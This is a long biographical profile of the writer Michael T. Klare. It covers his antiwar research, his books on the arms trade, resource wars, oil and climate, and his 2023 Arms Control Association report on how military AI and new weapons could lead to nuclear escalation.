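# Michael T. Klare: career, books and turn to military AI

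## What has Michael Klare's career been, from Columbia to the Arms Control Association?

Michael T. Klare, born in 1942, is an American writer on war, weapons and natural resources. From 1985 to 2018 he was Five College Professor of Peace and World Security Studies at Hampshire College in Amherst, Massachusetts. He is also defense correspondent of The Nation, a left-wing American magazine, and a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association (ACA), a Washington research and advocacy group founded in 1971. He has changed subject about once a decade, moving from counterinsurgency (war against guerrilla movements) to arms exports, then to "rogue states" and small arms, then to oil and climate, and lately to military artificial intelligence. He has largely kept to the same method, which is to read what the Pentagon writes about its plans and ask whether they make sense.

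### Columbia and the antiwar researchers

Klare grew up in New York City and studied art history and architecture at Columbia University. He stayed for a master's degree in architectural history and taught for a while at Parsons School of Design, as he told Brian Lamb in C-SPAN's *Rogue States and Nuclear Outlaws* (1995), a television interview about his book of that name. Jonah Raskin, a friend since their undergraduate years, recalls in *Why do men keep making war?* (2022) that they both belonged to Action, a campus party that called for an end to the Cold War and for the college to stop treating students as children. Klare left architecture because of the Vietnam War. He said in Raskin's *Michael T. Klare on War and Terrorism* (2011) that he could not concentrate on his studies and wanted to understand the strategies that had led the United States into the war.

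Small research groups in the antiwar movement traced who supplied the war and who profited from it. World BEYOND War's *Researchers Against the War Machine* describes one of them, NARMIC in Philadelphia, whose staff of recent graduates lived on "bare subsistence wages." Klare focused on universities. For the North American Congress on Latin America (NACLA), a research group in New York, he compiled *The university-military complex* (Klare, 1969), a 59-page directory with supporting documents. An 88-page sequel, *The university-military-police complex* (Klare, 1970), also covered policing. Klare and Brightman wrote about the professors and think-tank researchers who worked on counterinsurgency in *Social Research and Counterinsurgency, Part II*. NARMIC's own collection on policing, *Police on the Homefront* (McNabb, Flitcraft and colleagues, 1971), listed the 1970 directory among "the beginnings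 of critical, radical analyses" and included details of where to buy it.

Klare later said that such exposures led most American universities to adopt policies against classified research on campus. He was judging his own movement, and the effect of the directories is hard to separate from that of the protests around them.

His first book, *War Without End: American Planning for the Next Vietnams* (1972), covers some of the same ground on a larger scale. Nancy Abramoski's *Book Review* (1973), in the radical magazine Science for the People, follows its argument closely. Klare argued that American business needed poor countries for raw materials, cheap labor, markets and investment, and that U.S. foreign policy served that need. By the end of the 1950s, revolutionary movements threatened these interests. The Kennedy administration therefore stopped relying on massive nuclear retaliation alone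 and built up "flexible response," a non-nuclear capacity to meet a crisis anywhere. Klare identified four parts of it: troops who could deploy quickly, an "electronic battlefield" that pointed toward automated warfare, local armies with American training and equipment, and social programs to win over the population. The local armies were the first line of defense, and American troops and electronics came in only when those armies failed.

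Vietnam was the testing ground, and Klare could cite General Maxwell Taylor, who told a congressional committee in 1963 that it was a "going laboratory." Klare also showed how civilian scholarship reached the planners. One research center kept a computerized index of all anthropological studies produced in the United States, including doctoral dissertations. The military copied and circulated the useful ones, mostly without the authors' knowledge.

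Klare's book documents the planning heavily, and Abramoski, who admired it, found some chapters so dense that they read like a reference work. Klare also concluded that American business could keep its wealth and power only through counterrevolution, and that the country therefore faced an endless series of limited wars. Contracts and strategy papers can't establish that much larger claim about history, but Abramoski shared Klare's politics and did not challenge him on it.

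### Washington and the arms trade

From 1977 to 1984 Klare worked in the Program on Militarism and Disarmament at the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing research institute in Washington. During this time The Nation asked him to write regularly on defense. His attention moved from American troops to American weapons used by others. *Supplying Repression*, first published in 1978 and revised with Arnson in 1981, dealt with U.S. support for authoritarian governments. A shorter work, *Beyond the "Vietnam Syndrome"* (1981), covered American intervention in the 1980s, and he returned to that theme in *Low-Intensity Warfare* (1988), a collection he edited with Peter Kornbluh.

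Klare's main book of the period is *American Arms Supermarket* (1984). He took the title from Hubert Humphrey's description of the United States as a kind of arms supermarket, open to any customer. King (1985) reported the book's figures in The Texas Observer. U.S. military sales rarely passed $1 billion a year in the 1950s and 1960s, averaged $12 billion in the late 1970s and reached $21 billion in 1982. Sales from 1971 to 1980 totaled $97.6 billion, about eight times the total for the previous twenty years. American prices roughly doubled in the 1970s, so inflation can explain only a small part of the increase. Klare also counted direct sales to foreign police, which these totals leave out. Between September 1976 and May 1979, American firms sold police forces in the Third World 615,612 gas grenades, 126,622 pistols and revolvers and 56 million rounds of ammunition. At least a third of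 the 82 buyer countries had drawn repeated complaints from Amnesty International and similar groups about human rights abuses.

Officials defended arms sales as a source of security and influence. Klare cited Iran as a counterexample. He argued that the Shah fell partly because he had spent billions on the latest American weapons while neglecting his people's needs. The example is stronger as evidence against the claim about influence than as an explanation of the revolution, which had many causes. Klare wanted Washington to judge sales case by case rather than ban them, and to consider the danger that well-armed rivals pose to all their neighbors.

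A reviewer for MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, thought the book's two chapters on that region were perhaps its strongest, but asked Klare to adopt "a less lecturing tone" (*Klare, American Arms Supermarket*, 1986). The reviewer also noticed that Klare, after showing how arms sales kept dictators in power, wrote that the principal goal of U.S. foreign policy had always been a just and peaceful world order. That claim is strange coming from Klare, who had also written *War Without End*. One plausible reading is that he was now writing for policymakers as well as for the movement, and had begun to argue from policymakers' stated aims.

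### A chair shared by five institutions

In 1985 Klare moved to western Massachusetts for a post in peace studies, the academic study of the causes of war and how to prevent it. He already had, or would soon have, a Ph.D. in political science from the Graduate School of the Union Institute, a school for adult learners in Cincinnati. Peace studies draws on history, psychology, economics, international relations and other disciplines, and has always had close ties to protest movements. In her introduction to McElwee, Hall and colleagues' *Peace, Justice, and Security Studies* (2009), Barbara Wien divides the field's American history into four waves: plans for world law in the 1950s, the civil rights and Vietnam years, the nuclear scare under Ronald Reagan, and the broader programs that followed. She counts 29 undergraduate programs in the United States in 1981 and more than 320 programs by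 2009, though the later figure seems to include graduate degrees.

Klare arrived in the middle of the Reagan-era wave of courses, whose teaching Wien criticizes harshly. Drawing on surveys of the time, she reports that some courses trained students in weapons and deterrence theory without bringing disarmament any closer. Others offered much advocacy but little analysis.

The Five Colleges are Amherst, Hampshire, Mount Holyoke and Smith Colleges and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, neighbors that share some courses and teaching posts. The consortium's director of academic programs told UMass Amherst that no single campus can house every interdisciplinary field. Groups of departments usually propose the shared posts, which help bring specialized or emerging fields into the curriculum, according to Smith College (2006). According to Five Colleges' *Joint Faculty Appointments*, each professor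 in a shared post has one home campus, which runs reviews and promotions with advice from the others, and many teach on the other campuses in rotation. Klare, whose home campus was Hampshire, compared himself to an itinerant preacher.

As holder of the chair, Klare also directed the Five College Program in Peace and World Security Studies (PAWSS). Anthony Lake, a Five College professor of international relations who became President Clinton's national security adviser, had helped set up the program.

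The program's curriculum guides offered teachers elsewhere sample course plans and essays on how to teach the subject. The fifth edition, Thomas and Klare's *Peace and world order studies* (1989), was a 666-page PAWSS publication. Much of it became outdated after the Berlin Wall fell and the Soviet Union broke up. Klare edited the sixth edition alone and replaced "world order" in the title with "world security."

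Calkins reviewed the guide for a Quebec journal in *Peace and World Security Studies* (1995). The guide contained 38 course plans in 14 categories, including nuclear weapons, North-South relations, the environment, feminism and nonviolent activism. One of its central ideas was "structural violence," Johan Galtung's term for the harm that unjust institutions and unequal distribution of resources do without direct violence. According to the guide, structural violence kills more people each year than war. Calkins recommended the book but thought the essays seemed to come from writers who had not seen the course plans. Calkins also objected that, without an index of assigned authors, a teacher could not easily tell which texts most courses had in common.

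Klare also co-edited *World Security*, a collection that went through three editions between 1991 and 1998. The seventh curriculum guide, which other editors produced in 2009, included his course on global resource politics. His students may have nudged him toward this subject. In 1995 he told Lamb that missiles and bombers bored them and that they worried about deforestation and population.

### Rogue states and small arms

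In *Rogue States and Nuclear Outlaws* (1995), Klare asked why the United States still spent some $270 billion a year on its military after its main enemy had disappeared. He argued that the Pentagon had looked for new enemies. Washington applied the word "rogue" to states that were both hostile to the United States and seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but not to friendly governments with similar ambitions. Planners then sized the armed forces to fight two rogue states at once.

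Klare's best evidence concerns timing and comes from an official history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which he found in a government publications catalog he checked routinely. The history describes private arguments between November 1989 and the spring of 1990. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney wanted to keep presenting the Soviet Union as the threat, while General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted a new strategy aimed at regional powers. Powell won, and President Bush announced the strategy on August 2, 1990, in a speech written weeks earlier. Iraq happened to invade Kuwait the same day. The Gulf War therefore cannot have produced the policy, but it made the policy look right and, in his view, cut off the debate Congress should have had.

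Readers disagreed most sharply about motive, which the dates do not settle. Klare told Lamb that arms companies pushed hard but were not the driving force. He blamed the interests of the military as an institution, which faced the loss of jobs, prestige and purpose. In 1972, by contrast, he had traced strategy to the needs of American capital. Caleb Rossiter praised the logic of *Rogue States and Nuclear Outlaws* but called the book "nearly irrelevant". He argued that ideas no longer shaped defense policy at all, because arms makers had captured the political process and Congress was dividing up contracts. If he was right, refuting the Pentagon's arguments would change nothing. But his account makes Powell's quarrel with Cheney hard to explain, since the two officials had the same contractors to please and still fought for months over which threat to plan against.

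Publishers Weekly's review of *Rogue States and Nuclear Outlaws* (1995) highlighted Klare's warning that demonizing rogue states could lead Washington to overreact in crises that diplomacy might settle. Kirkus Reviews found the book "unexciting but very sensible," but complained that it assumed the Pentagon could do no right. It also named one major flaw, that Klare had not considered that Russia might try to recover the former Soviet empire. Later events supported that objection, and by January 2022, weeks before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Klare himself ranked a war between NATO and Russia among his three main worries.

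Klare wanted forces trained for multinational peacekeeping and rescue rather than prepared for more Gulf Wars. He expected future trouble to look like Bosnia, where he favored a more active United Nations role, though many of his colleagues at The Nation did not. His work on small arms fits this view, because militias in collapsing states fight with rifles and grenade launchers. Arms controllers had largely ignored these weapons and focused on missiles and tanks. He co-edited *Lethal Commerce* (1995) on the small-arms trade, wrote *A Scourge of Guns* (1996) with David Andersen on the spread of small arms in Latin America, and co-edited *Light Weapons and Civil Conflict* (1999). In 1998 he and Jeffrey Boutwell made the case for attention to them in Arms Control Today, the ACA's journal, and called small arms "the real instruments of war."

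### Since 2018

Klare held the Five College chair for 33 years and retired in 2018, according to Forum on the Arms Trade's *Michael Klare*. The Arms Control Association gives no starting year for his fellowship, but its *Michael Klare, Board Secretary and Senior Visiting Fellow* describes his retirement as recent and his work as a fellow as still to come, so he probably began in 2018 or soon after. He works there on emerging military technology, especially autonomous weapons.

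Klare still holds several of his posts. The Nation's *Michael T. Klare* (2010), an author page the magazine keeps up to date, lists him as defense correspondent and ACA fellow, with articles up to June 2026. QOSHE's *Michael Klare* (2026), a copy of a profile his friend Raskin wrote for CounterPunch, lists him as an ACA board member in January 2026. UMass Amherst's *Michael Klare* also lists an adjunct position in political science. He no longer holds the chair. Hampshire College's *Michael Klare* calls him professor emeritus and director of PAWSS in the same sentence, but the directorship looks out of date.

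Hampshire is about to close. Its trustees informed the state on April 13, 2026, and teaching ends on December 31, according to the Massachusetts Department of Higher Education (2026). In Hampshire College's *Closure Information* (2026), the president and trustees write that they tried to raise enrollment, refinance debt and sell land, but fell far short on all three. They do not mention PAWSS. The closure does not seem to eliminate Klare's old chair, because the Five Colleges list of shared posts for 2026–27 already has none in peace and security studies.

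Biographies disagree about how many books Klare has written. UMass Amherst says "a dozen," Media Education Foundation's *Michael T. Klare* gave thirteen in about 2008, Raskin gave fourteen in 2011, and the author's note in an e-book listing of *Rogue States and Nuclear Outlaws* (2025) gives fifteen. Most of the difference comes from when the biographies were written and how they count edited volumes. The total is sixteen if each title is counted once, regardless of editions. Five are edited collections, three are shorter or co-written works for research institutes, and eight are full-length books by Klare alone. Five of those eight, beginning with *Resource Wars* in 2001, are about energy, resources or climate.

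## What do his books on oil, resources and climate argue, and how well have they held up?

In 1972 Klare argued that American business needed the raw materials of poor countries. In 2001 he made the wider claim that competition for raw materials would become a leading cause of war around the world. His later books apply this idea to American oil policy and to the hunt for the last hard-to-reach deposits, and the most recent is about climate change.

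### *Resource Wars* (2001)

Klare doubted two popular explanations for the wars of the 1990s, Samuel Huntington's "clash of civilizations" and the theory that the end of the Cold War had let old ethnic hatreds loose. In a talk at the Carnegie Council in New York about his book *Resource Wars* (2001), he began his own explanation with demand for resources. The world's population had grown from about 1.5 billion to 6 billion in a century, and the use of water, oil and minerals was growing two or three times as fast as population. Industry was also spreading to China, India and Brazil.

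Klare did not think supply could keep up. He expected easily available oil to start running out by the middle of the century, and people already used about half of the fresh water available each year. Many sources also had more than one claimant. China had clashed with Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia over islands in the South China Sea, and Egypt and Israel had both said they would use force to protect their water.

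Klare granted that prices, new technology and cooperation would settle many of these disputes. He worried most about "securitization," in which a government declares a resource vital to national security and then prepares to fight for it. His clearest example was the Carter Doctrine of January 1980, in which President Carter promised to use any means necessary, including military force, to keep oil flowing from the Persian Gulf. A smaller example was Papua New Guinea, which hired mercenaries to retake the island of Bougainville, with its huge copper mine, from separatists.

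The book's conclusion, quoted in Richard Matthew's review *Oil and war do mix* (2002), went further than the talk. Klare wrote that future wars would "largely be fought over the possession and control of vital economic goods." Europe's east-west divide would "lose all strategic significance," while the Caspian basin and the South China Sea would matter more. He was right about the South China Sea. The Caspian stayed calmer than he feared. Fettweis pointed out in *No Blood for Oil* (2009) that the surrounding states had agreed on pipeline routes and were settling the sea's legal status without anyone threatening force. Klare was badly wrong about Europe. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that war had much more to do with territory and political allegiance than with scarce resources.

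Matthew thought the chapters on oil were the strongest and called the single chapter on minerals and timber "almost an afterthought." His main complaint was that Klare ignored several scholars who had already argued that states can almost always buy a resource, or find a substitute, for less than the cost of a war.

### *Blood and Oil* (2004)

Klare's next book, *Blood and Oil*, dealt with oil and the United States. Its first chapter opens in Tampa, Florida, home of Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Gulf. Publishers Weekly identified four trends behind the book's argument: the United States needed more and more imported oil, its suppliers were increasingly unstable or unfriendly, the risk of violence was growing, and so was competition for a supply that would probably shrink. Klare (2004), again at the Carnegie Council, also warned that Washington had made oil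 policy a military matter. He wanted a rapid move to a "post-petroleum economy."

The history starts in February 1945, when Franklin Roosevelt met King Ibn Saud of Saudi Arabia aboard an American warship in the Suez Canal. Roosevelt's administration had considered creating a government-owned company to produce Saudi oil but left the work to private firms, on the understanding that American forces would protect them if necessary. Nixon relied on Iran and Saudi Arabia to police the Gulf with American weapons, part of the arms trade Klare had tallied in *American Arms Supermarket*. That arrangement collapsed when the Shah fell in 1979, and the Carter Doctrine replaced it. Reagan cited the doctrine when he put Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag during the Iran–Iraq war, the first President Bush cited it for the 1991 Gulf War, and Clinton cited it for a further military buildup.

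Klare predicted that foreign oil would require "an ever-increasing payment in American blood," a line the energy website Resilience quoted in September 2004. In 2008, the Media Education Foundation released a documentary based on his book *Blood and Oil*, with the same title.

### "Extreme energy" and the shale boom

Klare extended the argument beyond the United States in two more books. *Rising Powers, Shrinking Planet* (2008) added China and India to the competition, and *The Race for What's Left* (2012) argued that the easy deposits were nearly gone, so companies and governments were moving into the Arctic, the deep sea and other difficult places. Klare called the oil and gas they found there "extreme energy," meaning fuel that companies can extract only at high cost and risk. He included fuel from deepwater wells, tar sands and fractured shale.

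When *Blood and Oil* appeared, official forecasts supported Klare. U.S. net petroleum imports peaked in 2005 at about 12.5 million barrels a day, or 60 percent of consumption, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA). That year the EIA forecast that the share would reach 68 percent by 2025. Penguin's summary of the book gives Klare's own figure as 60 percent by 2010.

The share had in fact dropped to about 49 percent by 2010, and in 2020 the United States became a net exporter of petroleum for the first time since at least 1949. It still imports more crude than it exports, but its net exports of refined products more than make up the difference. U.S. crude production rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 13 million in 2024, mostly because of shale. The world also used less oil than forecasters expected. Fettweis cites an EIA projection of 119 million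 barrels a day by 2025, but actual use was around 104 million. Oil wasn't scarce, either. Responsible Statecraft reported International Energy Agency projections that supply would grow by 3 million barrels a day in 2025 and demand by only 830,000.

Klare misjudged how supply responds to price. In *Clearing the Air* (2008) he wrote that most mines and oil fields in stable countries were exhausted, and his list of countries that could still raise production left out the United States. David Victor, a political scientist, replied in *Smoke and Mirrors* that high prices would make new sources viable, among them "shale in the western United States." Victor was right about the effect of high prices, but he was probably thinking of a different kind of shale from the one behind the US oil boom that followed. In 2008 that phrase usually meant the oil shale of Colorado and Utah, which still yields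 almost nothing, while the boom came from different formations in Texas and North Dakota. Klare later included oil from such formations in his category of extreme energy, but he took it mainly as a sign that the easy oil was running out and underestimated how much they would produce.

The shale boom therefore refutes Klare's forecast of growing import dependence and badly weakens his claim of scarcity, at least for oil. It does not affect his history of the American military commitment to the Gulf, but it creates a problem for his explanation of that commitment. If dependence on foreign oil kept American forces there, they should have had less reason to stay after 2020, yet they stayed. Part of the reason is that a cutoff in the Gulf raises the price of oil everywhere. Another part may be the institutional self-interest that Klare himself described in *Rogue States and Nuclear Outlaws*.

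### Do states fight for oil?

Victor had started the argument with Klare in *What Resource Wars?* (2007), where he wrote that classic resource wars make good material for Hollywood but "rarely occur in the real world." He argued that money from resources can prolong a conflict, but that the root cause is usually bad government.

Klare replied that Victor's definition, a war to grab valuable resources, was too narrow because it left out internal wars over who gets the revenue, such as those in Sierra Leone, Liberia and Sudan. His main example was the Niger Delta. Nigeria's central government had received some $200 billion from oil over forty years and almost nothing had reached the delta, so local militias attacked oil facilities and kidnapped foreign workers. The Bush administration helped arm the Nigerian forces fighting them, citing American oil supplies as a reason.

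Victor answered that looters take whatever is within reach, including foreign aid, and that the delta needed a more accountable government. He accepted Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as a classic resource war, the only one in recent memory, and used it to show why such wars are rare. Saddam Hussein lost about $100 billion trying to get 1.5 million barrels a day of oil and gas, while Exxon paid $80 billion for Mobil, which produced 1.7 million.

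The two men disagreed less about Nigeria than their tone suggests. Klare's wider definition is reasonable, and there is good evidence that weak states suffer internal fights over revenue. But that evidence can't support his warnings about great powers. In *The world is not enough*, which collects replies to Victor from Klare and others, Thomas Homer-Dixon wrote that very few serious scholars saw war between states as the most likely result of resource stress. He meant this as a defense against Victor, but it undercut Klare, who wrote in *Rising Powers, Shrinking Planet*, published the same year, that the contest for oil, if it continued on its present path, "can only lead to conflict among the major powers."

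Emily Meierding tested that kind of claim in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), which studies almost a century of international conflicts. Her conclusion, *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, reports no classic oil wars, meaning wars that states fight mainly to take oil. She found one "oil gambit," Iraq's attack on Kuwait. She argues that Iraq's regime attacked because it believed it faced destruction and had run out of other ways to raise money. She also found a few campaigns for oil inside wars that had begun for other reasons, including Germany's and Japan's in the Second World War, and fewer than twenty minor clashes. Conquest pays badly because local people resist, other states retaliate, fighting damages the wells and foreign investors stay away.

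In an earlier chapter, *Explaining the Oil Wars Myth*, Meierding presents Klare as a modern Malthus who described states as hungry "predators." She worries that such stories could come true if governments believe them and start to hoard supplies. She also quotes Klare voicing a similar suspicion in 1981, when he wrote that the Navy had "finally discovered a rationale for unlimited expansion" in the protection of imported raw materials.

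Meierding accepts that states may fight to keep a rival from controlling too much of the world's oil, as the United States did in 1991, or to change the government of an oil producer. Those motives fit most of the history in Klare's *Blood and Oil*, but not the idea that shortage would drive the great powers to seize oil from one another.

### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Matrices of Empire* (2026), in Phenomenal World, quotes President Trump's announcement that the United States would "take back the oil." His administration said it would control Venezuela's oil sales indefinitely, according to CFR's *Oil Power and the Climate Stakes of the U.S. Move in Venezuela*.

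In *"Take the Oil"* (2026), Klare argued that the plan for Venezuela's oil was a fantasy. Most of the country's untapped oil is extra-heavy crude that only a few companies can process. Output had fallen from 2.7 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 800,000 in 2023, and analysts thought that adding half a million would take about two years and $10 billion. With oil at $60 a barrel and world demand barely growing, he saw no reason for the big companies to rush in. He expected well-connected buyers to compete for the state oil company's assets, perhaps violently, and thought sabotage might draw in American troops.

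This is close to what Victor had told him in 2008, that taking oil by force doesn't pay. Other analysts used the same economics to deny that oil was the motive. Greg Priddy of the Center for the National Interest told Middle East Eye that if this was a war for oil, it was "about the dumbest" one possible, and IENE's *The Mirage of "War for Oil" in Venezuela* treats oil as secondary to drug charges, sanctions and regional signaling. But oil could have been the motive even if the plan was foolish. Trump had talked about taking other countries' oil since at least 2011. If he meant what he said, Venezuela counts against Meierding's claim that great powers would not fight wars to obtain petroleum. It doesn't support the idea that scarcity causes such wars, because the world had more oil than it needed.

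The violence Klare warned of did not come immediately. *Oil Wars* (February 2026), also in Phenomenal World, described how smoothly the operation had gone. Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, had taken over and was rewriting the oil law to let private companies in.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28 is a harder case. In *How Oil Fuels Conflict and War*, a May 1 interview with Steve Curwood on the radio program Living on Earth (2026), Klare called the attack on Venezuela "directly about oil." But in Iran, he said, Washington wanted control over the flow of oil to everyone else, because whoever holds the Strait of Hormuz "controls the world economy."

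His own articles make that hard to believe. In *Trump Risks a Greater Catastrophe in the Iran Conflict* (2026), published five days after the broadcast, he listed Trump's aims as bringing down Iran's clerical regime and ending its nuclear program. In *Trump's Fickle Iran Policy* (June 1, 2026), he relied on a New York Times investigation of how Trump decided to go to war. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had promised an easy victory, and the Israelis had called the danger to the strait negligible. If Trump had gone to war for control of the strait, he would surely have asked more about the chance of losing it. Klare ended that article by saying Trump had never set an overarching strategic objective, which makes it unlikely that he had a strategy about oil.

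His claims about the war's effects hold up better. Iran blocked the strait, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. *A Post-American Persian Gulf?* (Young 2026) reports that by April traffic had fallen to 5 percent of normal and pipelines could not make up the loss. The Philippines declared an energy emergency, and other Asian countries closed schools and factories. The United States, with its own oil, suffered much less, though gasoline reached its highest price in four years. Fettweis had argued that no producer or consumer had an interest in cutting off the oil. Meierding had relied on research by Eugene Gholz and Daryl Press, who thought the market could make up for most interruptions. Both positions now look too optimistic. But Gholz and Press also argued that American forces in the Gulf did little to prevent a closure of the strait, and the war supports that claim. The fighting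 had no clear end by summer. Bayoumi recounts in *Let's call Trump's approach to Iran what it is* that Trump was still threatening large attacks and calling them off at the end of July.

Klare also admitted in the Curwood interview that one of his forecasts had failed. He said that ten or fifteen years earlier, he would have expected world oil demand to be falling and renewable energy to be dominant by 2025.

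### *All Hell Breaking Loose* (2019)

Klare's most recent book, *All Hell Breaking Loose: The Pentagon's Perspective on Climate Change*, returned to his old method of reading military documents, but this time he largely agreed with them. He arranged the dangers officers described as a ladder. The lowest rung is disasters abroad that call for American relief, such as the 2013 typhoon Haiyan in the Philippines. Above that, drought and hunger contribute to the collapse of weak states, and then food shortages, epidemics and migration spread the damage across borders. Next come clashes between major powers, for instance over a melting Arctic. The upper rungs are at home, where hurricanes and floods require troops and also wreck their bases, as Hurricane Michael did at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida in 2018. The title refers to the worst case, in which several of these things happen at once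 and the armed forces can't deal with them all.

Officers had been making parts of this case for years. Sherri Goodman, a former Pentagon official, and the retired general Paul Kern had worked on a 2007 study that called climate change a "threat multiplier." In *Bad Tidings*, their own reply to Victor, they defended it as ordinary military planning for future threats. Klare's contribution was to assemble such statements into one sequence and offer them to Americans who might trust a general more than an environmentalist.

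The weakness of that strategy is that Klare mostly takes the officers at their word. He had earlier been suspicious of how the services justify their size, and he might have asked whether climate change could serve the same purpose. The political scientist Neta Crawford has calculated that the U.S. military is the world's largest institutional consumer of oil, so it contributes to the problem its officers describe. Klare does discuss its fuel use, but he gives the services a good deal of credit for solar panels and fuel savings. Victor had already objected in 2008 that treating climate change as a military threat encourages "hardening, securing and protecting," when poor countries mainly need flexibility and fair government.

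Since 2025 the Pentagon's leaders have dropped the perspective on climate change that Klare described. In March of that year Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department "does not do climate change crap." The department canceled 91 research studies, including work on climate and migration. Hegseth also ordered officials to remove climate goals from plans and mission statements, but exempted work that protects bases and operations from bad weather.

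The exception suggests that Klare was right about the practical problem, since flooded runways disrupt the military under any administration. But he was too hopeful about how committed the military was to its views. When Klare was writing, during Trump's first term, officers kept much of their climate work going by avoiding the word "climate," and he took this as a sign of conviction. In the second term, one secretary undid most of that work within months. Klare still uses the argument, and told Curwood that people in the military describe climate change to him as an "existential threat" to the United States, and that giving up fossil fuels is therefore a matter of national security.

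## How did he come to military AI, and what did his 2023 report conclude?

In September 2019 Klare went to an intelligence conference at Georgetown University, where Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, spoke about what AI could do for the armed forces. Klare asked whether Shanahan had any doubts about AI in nuclear command and control. Shanahan answered that nobody was a stronger supporter of AI in the Defense Department, "but there is one area where I pause," and that area was nuclear command. The exchange opens Klare's *Assessing the Dangers* (2023), a report for the ACA on how new military technology could lead to nuclear war.

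Klare found the same mixture of enthusiasm and unease in official documents. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the White House, urged the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025. Its final report was 756 pages long, and Klare counted four pages on how to keep AI weapons from causing an unintended escalation.

### The turn after 2018

Klare had taken up the subject before he met Shanahan. Three of the six articles behind the report had already come out in Arms Control Today by the time of the Georgetown conference, although in his preface he places the conference at the start of his work on the report. The series began in December 2018 with an overview. In 2019 he covered autonomous weapons (March), hypersonic missiles (June) and cyberattacks (November), and in 2020 the automation of nuclear command (April) and possible remedies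 (December).

Klare gives no personal reason in the report for changing subject, so any motive is an inference. According to the acknowledgments, Daryl Kimball, the ACA's executive director, came up with the idea for the series and for collecting it. Timing may also have played a part, since Klare had just retired from teaching and the Pentagon was turning from counterterrorism to preparation for war with China or Russia, a shift he would have followed anyway as a defense correspondent. The topic was not entirely new to him, since he had written about the "electronic battlefield" in *War Without End*.

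He made the case to general readers in *Alexa, Send Nukes*, an article from about 2018 that The Nation republished from the website TomDispatch. It describes "hyperwar," combat so fast that people set broad goals and machines do the rest. Klare expected that commanders who could not keep up would first hand over conventional decisions to machines. Nuclear decisions might follow as the "firebreak," the gap between conventional and nuclear war, narrowed. He quoted Defense Secretary Jim Mattis, who expected people to keep a significant role for ten or fifteen years but "not for 100."

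That article is mostly about machines that launch nuclear weapons themselves. In the later, more careful report, people usually still give the order, and the danger is that weapons and computers lead them to give it by mistake.

### Four routes to nuclear use

The Arms Control Association posted the collected report, *Assessing the Dangers*, on February 7, 2023. Its central idea is strategic stability, which Klare uses to mean a condition in which nuclear-armed states refrain from using nuclear weapons first in a crisis because they expect devastating retaliation. He picked four technologies that he thought could upset this condition and were closest to use in combat. AI plays a part in all of them.

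The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ..." Klare treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The Phalanx gun on American warships can fire by itself at incoming missiles but can't search for targets, while Israel's Harpy drone circles an area for hours and attacks any radar it finds. He saw two ways such weapons could lead to nuclear war. A drone that had lost contact with its controllers might attack a command center deep in enemy territory, and the enemy would take this for a deliberate escalation. Or swarms of drones might hunt the submarines and mobile launchers that a country needs to retaliate, and its leaders might fire their missiles rather than lose them.

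This was still speculative in 2023. By Klare's own account, few weapons in service were fully autonomous, and the U.S. Navy had not yet deployed a purpose-built unmanned combat ship. The chapter gives as much space to whether robots can obey the laws of war, the question that diplomats at the United Nations have been discussing.

Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight. American planners want them for the first hours of a war, to destroy radars, missile batteries and command posts. Klare describes two mistakes a defender could make. In "warhead ambiguity," the defender can't tell whether an incoming missile is nuclear, because some models, such as Russia's Kinzhal and probably China's DF-17, can carry either kind of warhead. In "target ambiguity," the defender knows the warheads are conventional but sees them heading for equipment that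 its nuclear forces also use. Concern about the first problem led Congress to bar funding for hypersonic gliders on intercontinental missiles.

Klare exaggerates the time pressure. He writes that a defender might have only five minutes, the time a glider would need to cover 2,000 miles. That would require a speed of 24,000 miles per hour, or more than Mach 30, but the report's own table lists the DF-17 at Mach 5 to 10. At Mach 10, it would take about a quarter of an hour. Most ordinary ballistic missiles are hypersonic too, as he points out, so short warning is not new. His argument about uncertainty is stronger. Radar operators can work out where a ballistic missile will land, but a glider flies lower and can turn, which makes its target harder to predict.

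Klare also writes well about the politics of the hypersonic race. Admirals told Congress that China was ahead, much as their predecessors had emphasized the threat from "rogue states." Klare noted that a Chinese glider reportedly missed its target by 24 miles in August 2021, while an American one missed by six inches on a shorter flight. The Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, admitted that he had not seen all the analysis meant to justify the American program.

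The third route runs through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network of satellites, radars, computers and radio links that warns of an attack and carries launch orders. The major powers run their nuclear and conventional forces partly over the same links, which is cheaper and more convenient. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, calls this "entanglement". If one country hacked another's command network to blind its conventional forces, the victim's nuclear warning system could begin to fail too. Its leaders couldn't tell whether that was the purpose, and they might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming and launch first. Klare adds that hidden malware could do harm without being activated, because leaders who suspect it is there may stop trusting their own systems and assume the worst when they receive an unclear warning.

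His best evidence here is the Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which listed attacks on American NC3 among the non-nuclear attacks that nuclear weapons should deter. Klare read this as a statement that a cyberattack could justify a nuclear response. The review shows that the Pentagon had already connected cyberattacks with nuclear retaliation, but it does not prove that a president would carry out the threat, since it was meant to deter such attacks.

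Automated battle management is the last of the four. The Pentagon's main program, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), collects data from sensors across the services, sorts it with software and gives commanders a list of possible responses. In a test in September 2020, software interpreted the data, picked a response and directed a howitzer to fire at a mock cruise missile. JADC2 is mainly for conventional forces, but Gen. John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that "NC3 [nuclear command, control and communications] will operate in significant elements of JADC2." If software misinterprets a conventional battle, the error could therefore reach the people who watch for nuclear attack.

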